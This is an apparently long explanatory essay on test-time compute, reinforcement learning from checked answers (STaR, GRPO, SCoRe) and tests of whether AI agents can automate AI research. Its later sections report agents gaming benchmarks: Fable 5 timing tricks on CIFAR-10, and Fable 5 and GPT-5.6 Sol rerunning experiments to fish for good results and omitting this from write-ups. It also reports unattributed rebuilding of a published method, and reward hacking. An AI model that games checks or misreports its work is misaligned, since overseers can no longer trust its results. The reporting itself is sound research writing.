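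Current models have the same difficulty on tasks with no clear way to check an answer. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests whether agents can arrange scattered information into a sensible hierarchy. Combining three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, changed the score by half a point or less. Using the answer key to pick the best of the three runs added 4.5 points, so the runs included better answers that the system couldn't identify.

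### How performance rises with compute

In early work, each doubling of test-time compute raised performance by roughly the same amount. Brown and colleagues often saw this pattern in coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one of a model's attempts, and OpenAI saw it in o1's accuracy. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found that extra compute could let a small model beat one 14 times its size, but only on problems the small model already solved some of the time. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, expected accuracy to keep rising this way as long as an external verifier could recognise the right answer.

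Later measurements show how much the gains vary between tasks. McFadyen and colleagues, who work mainly at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), let models continue far beyond the usual token limits and resubmit their answers. These are the average gains across the six models, which came out between May 2025 and March 2026:

| Benchmark | Increase in tokens allowed per attempt | Gain in percentage points |
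|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software faults) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software were small partly because the starting limits were high. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an increase from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 percent. HealthBench scores, by contrast, hardly changed with a 600-fold increase. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only 12 of its problems.

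All these gains also overstate what a user would see, because the study credited each model with its best submission. Counting the first or last submission instead lowered scores on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, compared with 9.3 points when it wasn't.

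Long tasks in which an agent can test its own work seem to benefit most. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on simulated attacks and found that performance rose with the logarithm of compute, without levelling off. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and can use billions on one that takes a week. This helps explain the smooth rise in performance, because each increase in tokens lets agents complete some longer tasks.

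### Where longer thinking stops helping

More tokens can also make answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open models with 32 billion weights on 60 AIME problems, with token limits from 500 to 16,000. Each extra 500 tokens helped less than the last, and accuracy fell beyond 12,000 tokens. This could happen if the models kept revising and replaced right answers with wrong ones. But these models are small by current standards, and newer agents use millions of tokens productively.

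Models also write more on problems that they still can't solve. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy on puzzles fell from 83.8 percent on the easiest to 5.7 percent on the hardest. Across the models tested, the average answer grew from roughly 4,000–11,000 tokens to 20,000–61,000. The extra length didn't cause the failures, because the puzzles were harder too. But a long chain of thought doesn't show that a model is getting closer to the answer.

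On some tasks, extra effort has no visible effect. GPT-5.6 Terra's score on *InfoOrgBench* fell by 1.0 point at a higher effort setting, which is within the range of chance. That setting used only 12 percent more tokens. The three combined runs are stronger evidence, because they used three times as many tokens and also gained almost nothing.

### What a solved problem costs

If an attempt costs $10 and succeeds 5 percent of the time, a success costs $200 on average, assuming checking is free and reliable. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, a secondhand summary of AISI's cyber tests, reports that a run of up to 50 million tokens costs about $10 on average.

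When gains are logarithmic, further solutions quickly become expensive. Suppose a company tries 100 problems at $1 each, and every tenfold increase in spending solves 12 more. Going from $1 to $10 per problem costs an extra $900, or $75 per additional solution. The next tenfold increase costs another $9,000, or $750 per additional solution. Whether that is worth paying depends on the problem. Hardly anyone would pay $750 to correct a homework exercise, but it is very little for a proof that mathematicians have sought for decades.

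In a note for mathematicians, Dmitry Rybin calculates that one such result, described below, cost less than $100. He also estimates that GPT-5.5 Pro solves minor open problems in mathematics in 0.4 percent of attempts. If attempts were independent, it would take about 173 of them to have an even chance of success. A person or a program would also have to reject the wrong proofs.

### New results from long searches

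OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a conjecture the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected the number to grow only slightly faster than *n*, but the model used ideas from algebraic number theory to construct arrangements with many more pairs. The model was a general-purpose reasoning model, with no separate program directing its search. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. One of them, Jacob Tsimerman, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that AIs can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters than mathematicians".

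Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* describes how a staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Asked to try again, it coordinated about 60 agents for a day and a half. They ran thousands of numerical checks, reviewed one another's arguments and re-proved the main finding from scratch. They did not prove the hypothesis, but they showed that at least 67.2 percent of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6 percent. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens. Anthropic's mathematicians validated the result, and a proof checker accepted a formal version.

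In November, Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six proof-checking programs have accepted the proof. No person has repeated their check.

A machine-checked proof can still mislead people if its formal statement differs from the theorem they have in mind. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI published in October did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) therefore ran another of Claude's proofs through three independent checkers and also expanded every definition to confirm that the formal statement matched the original problem.

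These results are new knowledge, so test-time compute can do more than retrieve what a model has already learned. They also come from a field with unusually good verifiers. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most of AI's recent discoveries have been in areas where results can be checked relatively quickly.

### What remains after the answer

The search for zeros on the line didn't change Claude's weights or Anthropic's training method, since a theorem about the zeros doesn't help anyone build a better language model. If someone asks the same model a related question the next day, it starts without the 650 failed ideas or the successful one, unless a person or program has stored them where the model can read them.

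Storing results can make a large difference within a project. During the first Fermat project, Anthropic's agents proved 30,300 theorems in 11 days and used earlier ones to prove harder ones. The later team of 1,000 agents received 47 proved statements from that project and a list of intermediate goals, and it needed a third as many tokens. It also had a newer model, so the stored results may explain only part of the reduction. The accumulated knowledge was in files, and without them the same model would have had to prove the 47 statements again.

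### When the task is AI research

One can reply that finding a better training method is also a task, so a model that can find a new theorem by searching for long enough might find a new training method the same way. OpenAI made a similar connection when it announced the Erdős result, writing that AI would soon take a serious role in the creative parts of research, including AI research. The arithmetic of repeated attempts doesn't rule this out, but it does show how good the verifier would have to be.

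If an agent proposes 50 useless changes to a training method, and the developer tests each with an experiment that wrongly shows an improvement 5 percent of the time, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. When experiments are noisy, more attempts can therefore produce more false discoveries as well as more real ones. A sound proof checker avoids this problem because it rejects every invalid proof, so more attempts only raise the chance of finding a valid one.

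Useful methods may be rare, which would make the problem worse. Suppose 0.4 percent of proposed methods were useful, the rate Rybin estimates for minor open problems. If a verifier accepted 90 percent of useful methods and 5 percent of useless ones, only about 7 percent of the methods it accepted would be useful. To raise that share to 90 percent, it could accept no more than about one in 2,500 useless methods.

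Repeating experiments can help screen out useless methods. If two tests each pass 5 percent of useless methods and err independently, only 0.25 percent will pass both. Two training runs with different random starting weights are more likely to err independently than two language models that judge the same text. But repeating an experiment won't reveal a fault that both runs share, such as a program that lets test questions into the training data. An agent that searches for high scores may also find and exploit such faults, so it must not be able to alter the test.

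The checks also cost far more than checks of a proof. To compare two training methods, a developer has to train models with both, and those training runs could cost more than the agent's own reasoning over a long search. A developer can afford many runs on small models, but they are less conclusive than full-size runs, of which it can afford very few.

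## How checked answers are used to train the next model

A model's successful work can outlast the conversation if a developer trains on it. The procedure is a loop:

1. Give the model many problems whose answers a program can check.
2. Have it make one or more attempts at each.
3. Check every attempt.
4. Change the weights so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely.
5. Repeat with the changed model.

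### STaR

Researchers used this loop on language models well before o1. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and thousands of questions that came with answers but no working. They showed the model about ten worked examples and had it write a chain of thought and an answer for every question. A program discarded the attempts whose answers didn't match the key. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-J on the remaining attempts, meaning they continued its training on those texts, and used the improved model to produce the next batch.

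A question the model never gets right adds nothing to the training data, so the loop eventually stops improving the model. To use those questions as well, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the right answer as a hint and asked it for reasoning that led to that answer. They then removed the hint and trained on the reasoning as if the model had found it alone.

GPT-J at first got less than 1 percent of two-digit sums right. After 16 rounds of training, it got 89.5 percent of sums with up to five digits right, compared with 76.3 percent for a version trained on sums without the steps written out. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 72.5 percent, while a fine-tuned model 30 times its size scored 73.0 percent.

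The program checked only the final answers. Each CommonsenseQA question has five options, so a random guess passes one time in five. Some bad reasoning therefore probably entered the training data.

### Rewarding attempts relative to one another

STaR discards failed attempts, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also uses them to train the model. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) calls RLVR the dominant recipe for improving language models' reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes in detail how DeepSeek used it in training two models, R1-Zero and R1.

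R1-Zero began as a pretrained model with 671 billion weights, and DeepSeek gave it no worked examples to imitate. The model made 16 attempts at each question. A program checked its mathematics answers against a key and ran its code against tests. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same question. If attempt *i* earns the reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

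*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The algorithm changes the weights to make the two right attempts more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. It also limits how much one update can change the model and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

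The size of the push depends on how many attempts succeed:

| Right attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a success when most attempts at a question fail, and strongly discourages a failure when most succeed. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question.

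R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during 10,400 training updates. Renting the chips for this training would have cost about $202,000, not counting pretraining. The skill carried over to new problems, with the later model, R1, solving 75 percent of the 2025 AIME, which took place after its training.

R1-Zero gained much less on tasks where its answers were not checked during training. It scored 24.7 on AlpacaEval, which compares models' replies to general requests. DeepSeek-V3, which the company built from the same pretrained model by conventional training, scored 70.0.

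### The "aha moment"

R1-Zero checked its work more as training went on, although DeepSeek had not shown it how. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its steps. DeepSeek presented this behavior as a sign that the model had developed reflection through reinforcement learning alone.

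The algorithm can make checking a habit without anyone asking for it. If attempts that include a check succeed more often than other attempts at the same question, they get higher advantages on average, so training makes checking more common. But there are several reasons to doubt that this was a sudden discovery.

The word "wait" was almost absent from the model's answers early in training, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after update 8,000. At update 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer, and the answers became much longer. Some of the extra "waits" may have appeared only because the answers were longer.

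The pretrained model had also been trained on examples of reflection. Its training data included a large amount of written reasoning, and DeepSeek found that some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found reflective passages in answers from models that had only been pretrained, and cites several studies that trace the behaviour to pretraining.

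DeepSeek tried to rule out imitation of o1 by training Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released before o1. The trained model scored 22.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for the conventionally trained version. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on copying o1, but the model could still have learned self-correction from older text in which people correct themselves.

Using more reflective words doesn't necessarily mean making more corrections. Kang and colleagues found that over 90 percent of reasoning models' reflections leave the answer unchanged. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a small pretrained model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The trained version wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the original. But inserting reflective words into the original's answers by fixed rules didn't reproduce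 the benefit of the trained version's choices.

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) looked for a change inside the network by training probes to detect planted reasoning mistakes from the hidden states of a model with a billion weights. The probes did about equally well at all 13 stages of training tested, scoring between 0.80 and 0.84, where guessing gives 0.5. The model's accuracy rose by only 3.3 percentage points over that training, so the result may not hold for a model that improves as much as R1-Zero did.

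R1's conversational tone is even weaker evidence, because DeepSeek deliberately trained it on reasoning written in the first person. The company warns that the model's vivid reasoning patterns mainly reflect DeepSeek's engineering. Still, the training probably taught R1 a useful habit, since in Tsui's experiments it corrected most planted errors without a prompt, while DeepSeek-V3 had to be prompted with the word "Wait".

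### Training a model to revise its answers

A developer can also reward revision directly. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes SCoRe, a method developed at Google DeepMind. The model answers a question, is told there might be an error, and answers again. A program checks both answers during training, but in the final test the model revises unaided.

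Simpler methods had failed. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on examples of successful corrections, it learned to fix the mistakes in those examples but not the different mistakes it made after training. When they used ordinary reinforcement learning on the second answer, the model learned to write the best first answer it could and then barely change it, which earned as much reward during training as a real correction.

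SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. In the first, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. This gives the model practice at repairing answers and prevents it from doing all its work in the first. In the second stage, both answers earn a reward, and the second also earns a bonus of

α(*r*₂ − *r*₁),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rewards for the two answers. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which rebuilt SCoRe for comparison, set α to 10. The second answer then earns 11 for repairing a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for staying wrong, and −10 for spoiling a right one.

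Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on 500 competition problems:

| | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

All the percentages are shares of the 500 problems. The paper's headline figure is a 15.6-percentage-point improvement in self-correction, from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Most of the improvement, 14.4 points, came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and the other 1.2 came from correcting more wrong answers.

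On a standard programming test, another Gemini model repaired 15.2 percent of its programs after SCoRe training, up from 7.9 percent. After training, its revisions raised its accuracy by 12.2 points.

Kumar and colleagues also trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash only to get its first answer right. Its first answers scored 61.8 percent, and revising them lowered the score to 59.4. So a model trained to answer correctly can still make its answers worse when it revises them without help. SCoRe's 64.4 percent is only 2.6 points above this version's first answers, a difference of 13 problems out of 500, and reaching it requires answering every question twice.

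### Passing reasoning on to other models

DeepSeek used R1-Zero's answers to build R1. It collected several thousand that were right and readable, had people and another model rewrite them in a more natural style, and fine-tuned the pretrained model on the rewritten answers. After a round of reinforcement learning, the new model produced about 600,000 checked examples of reasoning. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the pretrained model again on these and 200,000 examples of other tasks, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

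Gwern described something close to this when he wrote that o1 would generate training data for the next model. The benefits of the extra passes varied. From R1-Zero to R1, accuracy on the AIME rose only from 77.9 to 79.8 percent, and the score on graduate-level science questions fell from 75.8 to 71.5. But the programming contest rating rose from 1,444 to 2,029, and the AlpacaEval score rose from 24.7 to 87.6. DeepSeek mainly wanted a more readable and more generally useful model, so these results don't show how far repeated passes could raise mathematical ability.

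DeepSeek also used the same 800,000 examples to improve much smaller models. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and these outputs included long chains of thought. DeepSeek tried distillation and reinforcement learning separately on the same pretrained model, which had 32 billion weights. The model scored 72.6 percent on the 2024 AIME after distillation, compared with 47.0 percent after more than 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning. A distilled model with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9 percent, three times the score DeepSeek reported for GPT-4o.

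Distillation is efficient because the small model doesn't have to find the solutions itself. It also gets a target for every token, while reinforcement learning provides only one score for an attempt that may be thousands of tokens long. But distillation needs a more capable model to copy. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger pretrained models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

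### New ability or greater reliability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Yue and colleagues tested this by comparing the share of problems that models solve at least once when given many attempts at each. If training adds abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model (the model before this training) can't solve however often it tries.

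In one study, models trained on checked answers solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version at 128 attempts. During another training run, accuracy with one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

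Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the range of problems it can solve. For example, a model might solve one problem in 30 percent of attempts and another in 1 percent. If it solves the first in 80 percent of attempts after training but never solves the second, its average accuracy has risen from 15.5 to 40 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve the first and have a 92 percent chance of solving the second, while the trained model would solve only the first.

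With so many attempts, a base model might also reach a right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought for the 25 hardest school problems that a base model had solved, and found at least one sound chain for 24 of them. They also found that distilled models beat their base models no matter how many attempts both were given, so the test can detect new abilities when they exist.

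The main reply was that the training had been too short or the problems unsuitable. ProRL trained a model for longer and reported that it solved problems its base model could not. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), ProRL's gains came on tasks where the base model was weak, such as puzzles with shapes made of letters. *RL Grokking Recipe* used reinforcement learning in stages to train a model on artificial problems designed to need new strategies, and the model learned to solve them all.

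In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model themselves, so they knew everything in its training data, which made the question easier to settle. The model learned rules for shortening strings of letters, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The harder problems needed more steps than the length limit allowed. The base model failed in all 1,024 attempts on the hardest 32 problems, but after reinforcement learning it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

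The model had learned to combine rules. For example, it could use the two above to replace "bae" with "a" in a single step. A STaR-like method that trained only on successful attempts improved faster at first but then levelled off, because it reinforced every step in those attempts, including invalid ones that happened to do no harm. GRPO also makes steps less likely if they occur more often in failures than in successes. The main result held for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, simplifying logic circuits.

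So reinforcement learning can produce strategies that a base model practically never uses, at least in controlled settings. But the parts of those strategies were not new, and most evidence from ordinary mathematics suggests that training mainly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. Zhang and colleagues had a base model write its own answers to AIME problems, but replaced its choice of token wherever the trained model's first choice differed. This changed about 4 percent of tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the trained model's gain. Forcing answers to begin with "Alright", as the trained model's did, recovered 35 percent of the gain alone. A single changed token can redirect everything after it, so changing 4 percent of tokens is a larger intervention than it sounds. Still, the base model could evidently do most of the reasoning once it was pointed in the right direction.

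Coverage doesn't always shrink. In Bangera and Gupta's model, it rose from 94.5 to 96.9 percent at 256 attempts. But coverage fell in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a very small experiment on a model with 14 billion weights. Training raised the model's accuracy on a single attempt by 2.1 points, but the base model solved more problems than the trained one when each had 64 attempts.

The distinction between reliability and ability matters less for long tasks than the dispute suggests. A model that gets each step right half the time completes a ten-step task about once in 1,000 attempts, so nobody would say it can do the task, even though it can do every step. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes the same task in about 60 percent of attempts.

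It is unclear how far these results apply to the strongest models. The studies used models with at most 32 billion weights and trained them far less than leading companies can. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release their base models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the models that proved the recent theorems.

### What keeps the loop from running freely

The loop needs problems of the right difficulty. If a model solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts, there is an 85 percent chance (0.99¹⁶) that a group of 16 attempts contains no success, and the model then learns nothing from that group. At one success in 1,000, the chance is 98 percent. Problems that the model almost always solves are equally useless, so the supply of useful problems shrinks as the model improves.

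*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that some training programs skip problems that the model fails on every attempt. This saves computation but doesn't help with the hardest problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most require new ways of reasoning give no training signal. It proposes ordering the training problems into a curriculum to help the model solve them.

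Verifier errors do more damage in training than in a search for a single answer. When right answers are rare, even a fairly accurate verifier can accept more wrong answers than right ones. Training rewards each of those wrong answers, so the model learns whatever gets them accepted and produces more of them in the next round.

A verifier that grades every answer accurately can still reward bad reasoning, because a model can guess the right answer. DeepSeek's training set included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, so a random guess would be right between an eighth and a quarter of the time. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding right answers doesn't ensure that the written reasoning supports the answer or even affects it.

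Reward hacking occurs when a model learns to exploit flaws in the reward. DeepSeek saw this when it used a second model to score R1's helpfulness. The scores kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. The company therefore used such scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's final stage, and used no learned scoring models to train R1-Zero.

Training also makes a model's attempts less varied, which reduces the chance of finding an unusual solution that later rounds could reinforce. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 16 answers from the base model had on average 15.6 different openings, compared with 3.2 for the trained model. Yue and colleagues made a trained model's choices more random to restore the variety, but its coverage stayed below the base model's.

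Rewarding novelty directly also has drawbacks. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, a bonus for novel attempts made the model worse at things it could do before the training. The paper instead trains one copy of the model to explore and a second copy on the first copy's successful attempts, after filtering them.

The last obstacle is that many fields have no automatic way to check answers. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because it was hard to tell whether they were correct. Proof checkers solve that problem for formal proofs, but nothing comparable exists for essays, legal advice or the choice of a research project. Developers can have another model judge the work, perhaps against a list of criteria called a rubric. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog post on these methods, notes that the trained model can then become only as good as the rubric and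 the judge.

### What people still supply

Models attempted the problems used to train R1 and also helped check the answers. An older DeepSeek model wrote programs that generated test cases for contest problems, and DeepSeek-V3 compared some answers with the key. People did the rest of the work. The problems came largely from exams and contests, and the developers used contestants' right and wrong programs to select the useful test cases. Human annotators rewrote and checked examples. The paper credits one researcher, Junxiao Song, with proposing GRPO.

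Models have since taken over more of this work. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement*, the developers of the open model Olmo 3 had another AI model write new versions of programming problems, with solutions and tests, and kept the versions whose solutions passed the tests. Another developer started with 102 million proposed code changes from the website GitHub and had an AI agent turn suitable ones into tasks that a program can check. People had written the original code and most of its tests.

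The second of the five claims, that better answers make better models, is therefore true where reliable checks exist. R1-Zero learned from its own checked attempts and became much better at problems it had never seen. But the formula for the advantage stayed the same throughout training, because nothing in the loop can change it.

Researchers later developed a variant of GRPO, called Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division by the standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to questions where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. An AI system that found such a change and showed that it produced better models would have improved the training method itself.

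## Whether AI agents can find better training methods

A programmer can remove the division from GRPO in a few seconds, but somebody first had to suspect that it did harm, and then had to train models with and without it and decide whether the difference mattered. An AI agent that finds better training methods has to do all of this work, and only part of it has the fast, reliable checks that reinforcement learning depends on.

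### The steps of a research project

A project like this one has six steps, although researchers often return to earlier ones:

| Step | In the GRPO example | Available check |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Suspect that the division harms training | None at first; later results may settle it after months |
| Design | Plan training runs that differ only in the division | Expert review |
| Build | Change the code | Test programs, within seconds or minutes |
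| Run | Train the models | Automatic monitoring, though a run may take weeks |
| Analyse | Decide whether the difference exceeds chance | Statistics and repeated runs, which cost computation |
| Judge | Decide whether the change is new and would help larger models | Expert opinion, or an expensive large run |

A model can attempt thousands of coding problems during training and learn from each result. It can't practise choosing research questions this way, because nobody can tell within seconds whether a question was worth asking.

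For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers, who thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. The research group Epoch AI has since divided AI R&D more finely, into six categories and over sixty tasks, and rates how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5.

Better methods also differ in how new they are. Tuning changes a number in a known method, such as how many attempts a model makes at each question. Recombination applies a known technique where nobody had used it before. Invention adds a technique that is new to the field.

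Muon is an example of an invention. It is an optimiser, a rule for turning a model's measured errors into changes to its weights. Human researchers devised it in October 2024 while competing to train a small language model as fast as possible, and it cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Even Muon relies on a much older procedure for approximating a matrix calculation, so it is hard to separate inventing a method from recombining existing ones.

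### Contests with a fixed score

That competition, the nanoGPT speedrun, is now also used to test AI agents. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs with 18 models in the summer of 2026. Each agent had to change the training program so that a model with 124 million weights reached a set pretraining loss in as few steps as possible. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps. They knew that a better one existed but had no internet access to look it up. The best human entry needed 2,600 steps.

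Each agent had eight chips, and the longest runs lasted more than a week. These are some of the best results:

| Model | Steps needed | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

Fable 5 thus recovered most of the improvement that human competitors had made to the starting program. But no run produced a fundamentally new method. The successful changes resembled published ones, such as limiting the size of weight updates and keeping the learning rate high for longer.

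Nearly all the models came up with the same ideas, but the stronger ones tested them better. Weaker models gave up on a whole group of ideas after one bad run, or treated a crash caused by their own bug as evidence against the idea. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique that way. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retried failed ideas after the rest of the program had changed. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that hurt individually but helped together.

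Luck affects these results. After 24 hours, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps, or 8 percent of the gap. Prime Intellect usually launched at least three runs and continued the most promising, so the table compares selected runs. The company also does not strongly believe that such methods would work in larger models. It mentions a similar test by the company Intology, in which agents recovered less than 10 percent of five months of human progress in about 2.7 days.

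A second speed contest uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Contestants try to train a network to 94 percent accuracy in the shortest time on a single chip. Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each had five runs of up to 100 million tokens, again without internet access. The record was 1.98 seconds, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on it. When they were given an older program instead, they cut its measured time by about 23 percent, mostly by shortening the training schedule.

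Fable 5 beat the record with a time of 1.83 seconds. Its program trained first on pictures shrunk to 24 by 24 pixels, then on slightly larger ones, and finally on the full 32 by 32. Developers have long used this technique on a bigger picture collection, but none of the public CIFAR-10 record programs had used it. Fable therefore improved on the record by combining existing techniques. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 considered the idea but never tested it. In one run, Opus wrongly recalled that the fastest existing programs already used it.

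Fable 5's real improvement was 7.6 percent, but the test measured 22 percent. Fable had moved some of the work to before the timer started. It also resubmitted its program many times to try to get a faster machine, and added a 60-second pause to let the chip cool before the timed part. It called only its other speed-ups "genuine", which suggests that it could distinguish them from these tricks. Fable often began using the tricks after it had reported that its work was finished and the testing program had prompted it to continue.

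*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists many more tests that are scored automatically. In PostTrainBench, agents have a fixed time to train small pretrained models further, and a program scores the results on question-answering tests. An agent can do well by choosing good data and settings for a known method, so a high score is evidence of a better model but not necessarily of a better method. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite their own programs and the system keeps versions that do well on programming benchmarks, but the agents cannot change some parts of the search procedure.

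### Matching a method that people had found

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that comes closer to a fair comparison between AI and human researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had to develop a new method for training a language model after pretraining, and the method had to beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch then compared their results with a human-developed method published too late for either model to have seen it.

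The human-designed method, SDPO, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), is itself a way of learning from mistakes. The older method, GRPO, penalizes every token of a failed attempt equally. SDPO shows the model its failed attempt together with feedback such as an error message. The model then recalculates how probable each token of that attempt would have been had it seen the feedback first, without writing a new attempt. Suppose a program failed because it called a function that doesn't exist. With the error message in view, the model gives that function's name a much lower probability and keeps the probabilities of most other tokens about the same. Training then moves the probabilities the model gives without feedback towards these new ones.

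On a generous reading, Sol's best method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it made training slower. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and left out gains that broke the rules of the task, the figure fell to 15 percent, and even that gain seemed to come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models overstated what they had achieved. They reran almost identical training runs and kept the best results, which makes a useless method look good. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will average about 1.5 points above the mean. The models' working showed that they understood this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up left them out. Both also described their methods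 at length without admitting how much those methods drew on existing work.

While Epoch was finishing the study, newer models came out that had probably seen the SDPO paper during training, but they still failed to match SDPO's results. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without saying so. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO and gave up after several experiments went badly. Fable 5 didn't produce a full solution even when given the text of the paper. These models therefore had trouble making the method work even when they already had the idea.

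This is good evidence that the models tested could not reliably replace a research team, but it comes from a single task. The task also sets a high standard, because SDPO is a human project that succeeded. Many human projects fail with more time and computation than the agents had, and most of those never become papers. A fairer test would be to give several human teams the same 3,000 hours and count how many found anything as good as SDPO.

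### Research without a score

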